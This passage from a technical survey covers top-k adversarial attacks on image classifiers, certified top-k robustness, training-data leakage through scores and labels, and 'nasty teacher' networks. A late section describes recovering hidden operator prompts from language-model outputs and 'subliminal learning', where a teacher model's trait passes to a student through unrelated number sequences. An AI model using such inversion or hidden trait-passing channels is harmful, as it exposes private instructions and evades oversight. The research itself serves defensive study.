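|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 4.63 | 84.8% | 5.08 |
| 15 | 98.5% | 6.18 | 70.6% | 6.28 |
| 20 | 91.8% | 7.80 | 59.6% | 8.65 |

On ResNet-50, QuadAttacK's success rate fell from 99.8% at k = 10 to 25.5% at k = 20. More computation made the changes much smaller. With nine settings of 60 steps each, QuadAttacK succeeded 99.9% of the time at k = 10 with changes of average size 1.94, while distillation succeeded 20.2% of the time with changes of average size 4.53. QuadAttacK needs full access to the network, its results do not carry over easily to other networks, and each step took about 13 times as long as a distillation step on ResNet-50.

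Controlling twenty places is still far from controlling the whole ranking, and for some networks no attack can produce every ranking. For example, if a network has a single feature f and its logits are f for fox, 0 for dog and −f for cat, "dog" is in the middle (or in a three-way tie) for every image. If a network has fewer than C − 1 features before its last layer, some weighted sum of the logits has the same value for every image, and any ranking that would need a different value is impossible. This limit applies to ViT-B, which has 768 features for 1,000 classes. An attacker can still hide the true class on such a network, because the ranking is independent of the true class as long as each possible ranking has the same probability whatever the true class is.

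### What an ordered attack leaves below place k

These attacks only keep the true class out of the first k places. Both versions of *GSBA$^K$* (2025) have the same limit. With 1,000 equally common classes and 20 random wrong targets, the first 20 labels reveal 0.03 of the 9.97 bits needed to identify the true class, and the other 980 places can reveal the rest.

These attacks may well leave the true class just below the top k, because it starts in first place and the attacker tries to change the image as little as possible. Zhang and Wu warn that the extended margin loss can leave it very close to the top k. If the true class always ended up in place k + 1, the attack would always succeed, yet anyone who knew k could identify the true class from the ranking. Success rates therefore measure control over the first k places, not how well the attack hides the true class. Measuring that requires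 applying the stricter test suggested earlier for privacy filters to the complete rankings.

### Disrupting the features at every layer

Ganeshan and colleagues designed their attack after reconstructing images from a network's internal features and noticing that the results looked very similar for clean photographs and those attacked with PGD. An attack on the final scores can evidently change the label without removing much of the information behind it.

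Their feature-disrupting attack works on every layer. At each position in a layer, it computes the average activation and treats activations above that average as support for the current prediction. It then changes the image to lower those activations and raise the rest. It uses neither the true label nor the final scores.

On PNASNet, one of the most accurate ImageNet networks at the time, the original label fell to an average rank of 512, compared with 336 for untargeted cross-entropy under the same limits. On Inception v3 the average was 669, further down than a random order would put it. But on an adversarially trained network with the larger of two allowances, the attack pushed the original label down less than cross-entropy did, to an average rank of 241 compared with the 302 given earlier.

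A test with image captions gives better evidence of whether information about the picture survives the attack. The researchers attacked photographs using an ordinary Inception v3, then gave them to a captioning program built on a further-trained copy of that network. CIDEr and SPICE score a caption by comparing it with human-written captions.

| Input to the caption program | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
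| Clean photographs | 103.2 | 18.1 |
| After untargeted cross-entropy | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| After the feature-disrupting attack | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Pure noise | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The captions kept about half their score after the cross-entropy attack, so they still described much of what was in the photographs, but after the feature-disrupting attack they were little better than captions for noise.

Of these attacks, this one gives the best evidence that a change can hide what a picture shows, but the evidence comes from only one classifier, which had not been trained on attacked images. The attack weakens a fox's strong features and strengthens its weak ones. If it does this consistently, the reversed pattern could itself identify foxes, and a classifier trained on such images might learn to recognise it.

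### Pictures with several correct classes

If a photograph shows a harvester and hay, keeping only "harvester" out of the top places hides little of what it shows. An ordered attack that excludes only the annotated class could choose "hay" as its first target. A top-k attack on a multi-label classifier has to put every correct class below place k. For the ranking to reveal nothing about the correct classes, the attack must make it independent of the whole set of them.

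Such an attack can succeed while common measures of multi-label accuracy hardly change. Suppose a picture has three correct classes out of 80, and the network ranks them in the first three places. An attack moves three wrong classes above them, so the share of correct classes among the first three falls from 100% to 0%. But multi-label researchers often measure the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong class in which the correct class ranks higher. The attack reverses only 9 of the 3 × 77 = 231 pairs, so this measure falls from 100% to 96%.

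By the same calculation, an attack that keeps this measure high is bad at hiding the content. If 96% of the pairs are still in the right order, only three wrong classes on average rank above each correct one. This misleads a user who sees only the top three labels, but the top six include every correct class.

### Proving that the true class stays in the top k

A defender may want the opposite, a proof that no small change can push the true class out of the first k places. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, derived one for classifiers that use *randomised smoothing*. Smoothing turns any classifier into a new one:

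1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Let the original classifier label every copy.
3. Count how often each label occurs, and return the k most frequent ones.

A small change to the image cannot alter these counts much, because it only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose the original classifier gives the true class to a share p of the copies. After a change of Euclidean length r, its share is still at least

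Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. By the same argument, a group of other classes with a combined share s can grow to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ).

The true class drops out of the top k only if k other classes each reach at least its share. If the combined share of t classes has an upper limit, the smallest of their shares is at most that limit divided by t. Jia and colleagues compare the true class's guaranteed share with this quotient for groups of 1 to k rivals. The largest perturbation size r for which the guarantee holds is the *certified radius*.

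### Why a top-k guarantee can hold where a top-1 guarantee fails

Suppose "fox" receives 40% of the labels, and we don't know how the other 60% are divided. One rival could have all 60%, so "fox" is not guaranteed to rank first, even without an attack. But three rivals cannot all have more than 40%, so "fox" is certain to be in the top three.

When we know only the true class's share p, the equation has a simple solution:

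r = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))).

The radius is positive whenever p is greater than 1/(k + 1). The true class therefore needs more than a half of the labels for a top-1 guarantee, but only more than a sixth for a top-5 guarantee. With p = 0.40 and σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Guarantee | Share the true class must exceed | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 50% | none |
| top 2 | 33% | 0.09 |
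| top 3 | 25% | 0.21 |
| top 5 | 17% | 0.36 |

Knowing more about the other classes can increase these radii. For example, if none of them had more than 30%, even the top-1 guarantee would have a small positive radius.

The defender estimates the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. Jia and colleagues used 100,000 per image and set cautious limits on the shares, so that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. They also proved that, with Gaussian noise, these limits alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change, some classifier that fits the limits would drop the true class from the top k.

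The table shows the share of test images whose true class is certain to stay in the top k under any change smaller than 0.5, with σ = 0.5.

| Data set | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

On ImageNet, 53.4% of the images have no top-1 guarantee at this radius, but about three in ten of those have a top-5 guarantee. Less noise gives better accuracy on clean images, but makes the certified accuracy fall faster as the radius grows.

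### When a guarantee prevents hiding

The certificate guarantees that the true class is among the top k, but not its position among them. Jia and colleagues leave guarantees about the order to future work. Even so, knowing that the true class is in the top five limits how well anyone can hide it.

Suppose all 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally common, the 62.8% figure holds for the images in question, and the attacker's changes are smaller than 0.5. The uncertainty left after seeing the smoothed classifier's top five labels is greatest when the true class is equally likely to be any of those five in 62.8% of cases and any of the other 995 classes in the rest. That maximum is 6.1 bits, compared with 9.97 bits before seeing any output, so the labels reveal at least 3.8 bits per image on average, whichever attack is used. Part of this may come from the top label alone.

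This makes it harder to protect a private photograph. An observer can apply smoothing to the published copy, and if the owner's change was smaller than the certified radius of the original, the true class is still among the k most frequent labels. Changes this small therefore cannot satisfy the independence condition against this observer.

The distillation attack needed a change of 3.45 to control the top ten places on an ordinary ResNet-50, and QuadAttacK needed 7.80 to control the top 20 on DenseNet-121. Both are far beyond the 0.5 radius covered by the certificates in the table, so the true class is not guaranteed to stay near the top after changes this large, though it may.

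## Withholding or altering the scores

The recovery methods described so far mostly require access to the scores. A company that runs a classifier as an online service (its *operator*) can return less than the full scores, or alter them before returning them. Either choice also affects honest users. Suppose a clinician submits a photograph of a skin mark, and the classifier ranks "mole" first and "melanoma" second. If the service returns only "mole", the clinician doesn't see the possibility they would most want to rule out.

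| Output | Leakage it removes | Leakage it leaves | What the clinician loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | the rest of the ranking, for a single query | what the label itself suggests | the second candidate and any sign of doubt |
| Top k labels in order | places below k | places 1 to k | how close the candidates are |
| Rounded probabilities | the order of classes that round to the same value | the order of the others | unlikely candidates, when the classifier is confident |
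| Noisy probabilities | small differences between classes | large differences | a reliable order and confidence |
| Full logits | none | all of it | nothing |

### How much a short list leaves

For ordinary mistakes, a short list of the top classes reveals nearly as much as the full ranking. In the earlier four-class example, the top label alone left about 1.357 bits of uncertainty about the true class. Adding the runner-up lowers this to at most 1.257 bits, and the full ranking lowers it to at most 1.254, so the runner-up accounts for 0.100 of the 0.103-bit reduction.

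The same is true of ResNet-50 on Places365. The 3.3-bit limit calculated earlier used only how often the true scene ranked first and how often it ranked in the top five, so it is the same for a reader of the top five labels as for a reader of all 365. Cutting the list to five may remove some leakage, but none of the leakage established from those two rates.

How much a top-five list hides after an attack depends on where the attack leaves the true class in the ranking. Untargeted FGSM left the true scene in ResNet-50's first five places for 64% of photographs, so a top-five list would still help an observer. Zhang and colleagues' attack put the true class last out of 1,000. Anyone who expects that attack can identify the true class from the full ranking, but a top-five list only rules out five classes, which provides 0.007 bits of information if the list is otherwise unrelated to the photograph.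 A short list therefore gives extra protection to people who have altered their photographs heavily.

### Probabilities that print as 1

Rounding can erase most of the ranking without changing the top label. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) describes this effect in softmax outputs with limited decimal precision. Let δ be the smallest positive number the output can show. Once the top class has a probability above 1 − δ, it is shown as 1 and every other class as 0.

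The table shows this for invented logits, along with a different kind of rounding.

| Logits for dog, fox, cat, horse | Two decimal places | One significant figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −2 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.09, 0.01 |
| 12, 4, 3, −2 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1, 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.0000008 |
| 12, 3, 4, −2 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0000008 |

Rounded to two decimal places, the last two rows look identical, although the runner-up is "fox" in one and "cat" in the other. Any class more than 5.3 logits behind the top one rounds to 0.00. Rounding each number to one significant figure is much coarser, but it preserves the order because it keeps the size of very small probabilities. An operator who wants to hide the ranking therefore has to limit decimal places rather than significant figures.

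Ozbulak and colleagues showed that the printed confidence can hide large differences in the logits. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox so that ResNet-50 labelled it "radio", and kept optimising after the attack had succeeded. Three versions of the image all had a printed confidence of 1, but their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52, so someone with the logits could recognise all three as attacks, even though their printed probabilities look like those of any confident prediction.

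Ozbulak and colleagues also raised the scores of two wrong classes together, far above all the others. Confidence in the top class then stayed near 0.6 however far they raised them, and nearly all the remaining probability went to the other chosen class. A user who sees 0.60 and 0.40 might take the second class as a plausible correction, but the attacker chose both. The true class is one of those whose probability appears as zero, and only the logits still show where it ranks among them.

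Rounding has less effect on ordinary mistakes if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, because the runner-up's probability is then often large enough to remain after rounding. This helps the clinician and an observer equally. The clinician loses the second candidate when the classifier is confidently wrong.

### Noise that also changes the top label

An operator can instead add random noise to the probabilities, but noise strong enough to hide the runner-up also makes the top label unreliable. If the noise on each score in the first row of the table has a standard deviation of 10% of that score, the order almost never changes. If the standard deviation equals the score itself, "fox" falls below "cat" in about 28% of replies, and "dog" falls below "fox" in about 27%.

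The operator could keep the top label fixed and add noise only to the other scores. But if the noise changes with each reply, an outsider can send the same photograph 100 times and average the replies, which cuts the noise to a tenth. The operator can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same photograph, although the outsider can still send copies that differ by a few pixels.

### What the scores reveal about training data

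Outsiders can also use the scores to learn about the data that trained the classifier. In *FaceLeaks*, Liew and Takahashi (2020) took a face-recognition network trained on 8,631 people and reused its inner layers in a smaller classifier for 20 other people. The attacker could see only the smaller classifier's outputs. The attacker had photographs of somebody outside the 20 and wanted to know whether that person had been among the original 8,631.

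Single photographs revealed almost nothing. The attack worked better when it combined many photographs of the same person and measured how the 20 scores varied together. The results below give the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random person from the training data above a random person from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Published output | AUC |
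|---|---|
| All 20 scores | 0.62 |
| Rounded to one significant figure | 0.62 |
| With noise of scale 0.1 | 0.62 |
| With noise of scale 1 | 0.49 |
| Between 2 and 15 top scores | about 0.57 |
| Top score only | 0.50 |

According to Liew and Takahashi, a shortened list of scores still leaks information because it includes the scores of wrong classes. Publishing two scores leaked about as much as publishing fifteen. They also note that, for honest users, noise makes the scores less certain and a shorter list makes it harder to judge how confident the classifier is.

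The 0.50 in the last row is weak evidence that a single score is safe, because a stronger attack can extract more from it. In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks to imitate the one under attack. About half had a given photograph in their original training data. The researchers then adapted all the networks to a new task with 20 classes, and trained another classifier to predict from a network's scores on that photograph whether the network had been trained on it.

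With all 20 scores, this attack reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 for an attacker who could query the original network. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of photographs from outside the training set, it identified 16.1% of the training photographs. An older attack that used only the confidence in the top label identified 3.1%.

One of their examples shows why the other scores help an attacker. Some networks had a photograph of a dugong, a marine mammal, in their original training data. After being adapted to a task without a "dugong" class, those networks gave the photograph higher scores for "elephant" and "platypus", while the score for "scissors" hardly changed. An attacker who sees only the top class misses most of this pattern.

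Abascal and colleagues also limited the output to the top five labels or the top one, each with its confidence. Their attack spread the missing probability evenly over the hidden classes. Even with one label, it did better than the older attack given the same information. The top label's confidence can therefore leak training data even when the other 19 scores are hidden.

### What labels alone still reveal

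Removing the confidence as well does not end this kind of leakage. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, tested membership inference against services that return only a label. Their *boundary attack* alters a photograph until its label changes and measures the size of the alteration. Networks tend to be more confident on their training images, so those images usually lie farther from a decision boundary. On the most overfitted of their CIFAR-10 networks, the average distance was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for others.

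They compared this with an attack that reads scores, before and after the operator applied *MemGuard*, a defence that adds carefully chosen noise to the scores.

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 network | AUC without MemGuard | AUC with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the scores | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Reads only labels | 0.87 | 0.87 |

MemGuard nearly defeated the attack it was built for but had no effect on the other, presumably because it left the labels unchanged. Limiting queries might not help much either, since 131 queries per image were enough for an AUC of 0.82 against the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network. AUCs may be lower for networks that overfit less. Strong regularisation and *differential privacy*, which limits the influence of each training example, each reduced the leakage but made the networks considerably less accurate.

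Li and Zhang did not try to recover true classes, but the same approach can be applied to that task. The earlier inequality, in which the top label reveals no more than the ranking, compares outputs for one image, whereas an outsider who can submit altered copies gets many top labels. They can use the second attack described earlier, searching for the nearest boundary to see which class lies behind it. They can also submit noisy copies and count the labels, as randomised smoothing does, to obtain a ranking that the operator never published. A rough ranking needs far fewer copies than a certificate does, but the counts are informative only if the network classifies noisy images well.

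Publishing only the top label makes the rest of the ranking harder to recover, and limiting queries makes it harder still. The lower ranks stay fully hidden only from someone who sees a single reply and cannot submit the image again.

### Training the network to give misleading scores

An operator can also change the scores during training, usually to stop competitors from copying the network by distillation. Label smoothing weakens the dark knowledge that distillation uses, but only as a side effect. *Undistillable* (2021) describes a method that weakens it deliberately, producing a network the paper calls a *nasty teacher*.

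The training loss has two parts:

cross-entropy on the correct labels − ω × (divergence from a comparison network's outputs).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the second term in the earlier formula for cross-entropy. Lowering the first part keeps the top labels accurate. Subtracting the divergence trains the network to make its outputs as different as possible from the comparison network's. Since the top labels must stay correct, most of the difference has to come from the wrong classes. The number ω sets the balance between the two parts.

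For the clinician, a misleading ranking is worse than no ranking. The nasty teacher still returns "mole", but its second candidate may be a class that an ordinary network would have ranked near the bottom. A clinician who doesn't know the network was trained this way could waste time on an irrelevant diagnosis and overlook melanoma.

Training a classifier to put the wrong classes in a very different order also doesn't guarantee that the ranking leaks less about the true class. If the training reversed the wrong classes, the ranking dog, fox, cat, horse would become dog, horse, cat, fox. Anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it and recover the original ranking.

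Nasty teachers appear to retain useful information. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways around the defence and reports that they increased what a student learned from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. The paper measured how well the student performed, so the result doesn't show how much the altered ranking reveals about individual inputs.

### Language models and hidden prompts

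A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are *tokens*, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary, and at each step it scores every token as a candidate to come next. The true class would be the token that actually follows. Most research on leakage from these scores is about a different secret, the *prompt*, which is the text the model received. The prompt may contain a user's private question or an operator's hidden instructions.

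*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes between recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities, for which it cites Morris and colleagues, and recovering it from the text the model writes. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved the first approach by using probabilities from several steps of the reply instead of one. Their rate of exact recovery was 2 to 3.5 times that of earlier methods, and in one case it rose from 17% to 60% of prompts.

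Using several steps is practical because a model's token scores are linear combinations of a much smaller set of internal features, so Nazir and Finlayson could compress each full list without loss. For the same reason, withholding only some of the scores may not protect them. For example, the image classifier ViT-B has 768 features for 1,000 classes. Someone who knows the weights of its last layer and sees 769 exact probabilities can generally calculate the other 231. Top-five lists and rounded values provide too few exact numbers for this calculation.

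An attacker who is denied every probability can still use the text of the model's replies. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* recovers a user's prompt from the text of one reply and an operator's instructions from the text of several, though it assumes that the attacker has full access to the model. *PTP* (2026) drops that assumption and trains an inverse model from scratch on text obtained by querying the target, without logits or other internal signals. Its formal goal is to find any prompt that would lead to an equivalent reply, so a recovered prompt can succeed without matching the original wording.

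Another experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, shows that apparently irrelevant outputs can pass on a skill. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their set-up:

1. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits with ten ordinary logits, one per digit.
2. It also has three auxiliary logits that do not stand for any digit.
3. A student network learns to reproduce only the three auxiliary logits.
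4. The student then classifies more than 50% of the MNIST test digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%.

The auxiliary logits presumably carry this information because they depend on the same inner layers as the digit logits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested one possible mechanism by letting the student adjust only the constants added in each layer. The student's accuracy stayed close to 10%, so the paper leaves the digit result unexplained, although it proposes an explanation for language models.

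*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the language-model version. Researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Researchers have found the effect in several models, but the paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that uses relatively little computation.

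None of these results measures leakage about an input's true class. Prompt recovery reveals the input itself, and the digit experiment transfers a general ability without identifying any particular image. The results still matter when an operator chooses which outputs to release, because withholding the scores for the ten digits would not have stopped the student from learning to recognise digits.

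### Keeping the scores inside the service

Some of the best tools for undoing an attack, such as the logit corrector and the noise test, need the full logits. But if an operator publishes the logits so that users can run these tools, other people can use the same logits to identify what a privacy filter was meant to hide, infer training data, or copy the network.

The operator can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the logits internal. The service would check each image for signs of an attack, correct the answer where possible, and return only the resulting label. It could give the clinician a second candidate through an account with a limited number of queries, while anonymous users receive one label. Using the logits internally also preserves information that rounding destroys, such as the logit of 4,000 behind a printed confidence of 1. An operator who uses a nasty teacher would also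 need to keep an ordinary network, because the nasty teacher's scores for lower-ranked classes might mislead the correction.

An operator can withhold or alter the scores only if the network stays private, because anyone who can download the weights can compute the logits. Even then, an observer with a different classifier may not need the operator's scores.

Withholding or altering the scores also does not protect someone who altered a photograph to hide its content from the operator. The operator still has the logits, and its correction treats malicious changes and changes made for privacy the same way. If the correction works, a photograph of a hospital that its owner had disguised as a server room is labelled "hospital", and everyone who receives the label learns what the owner was hiding.
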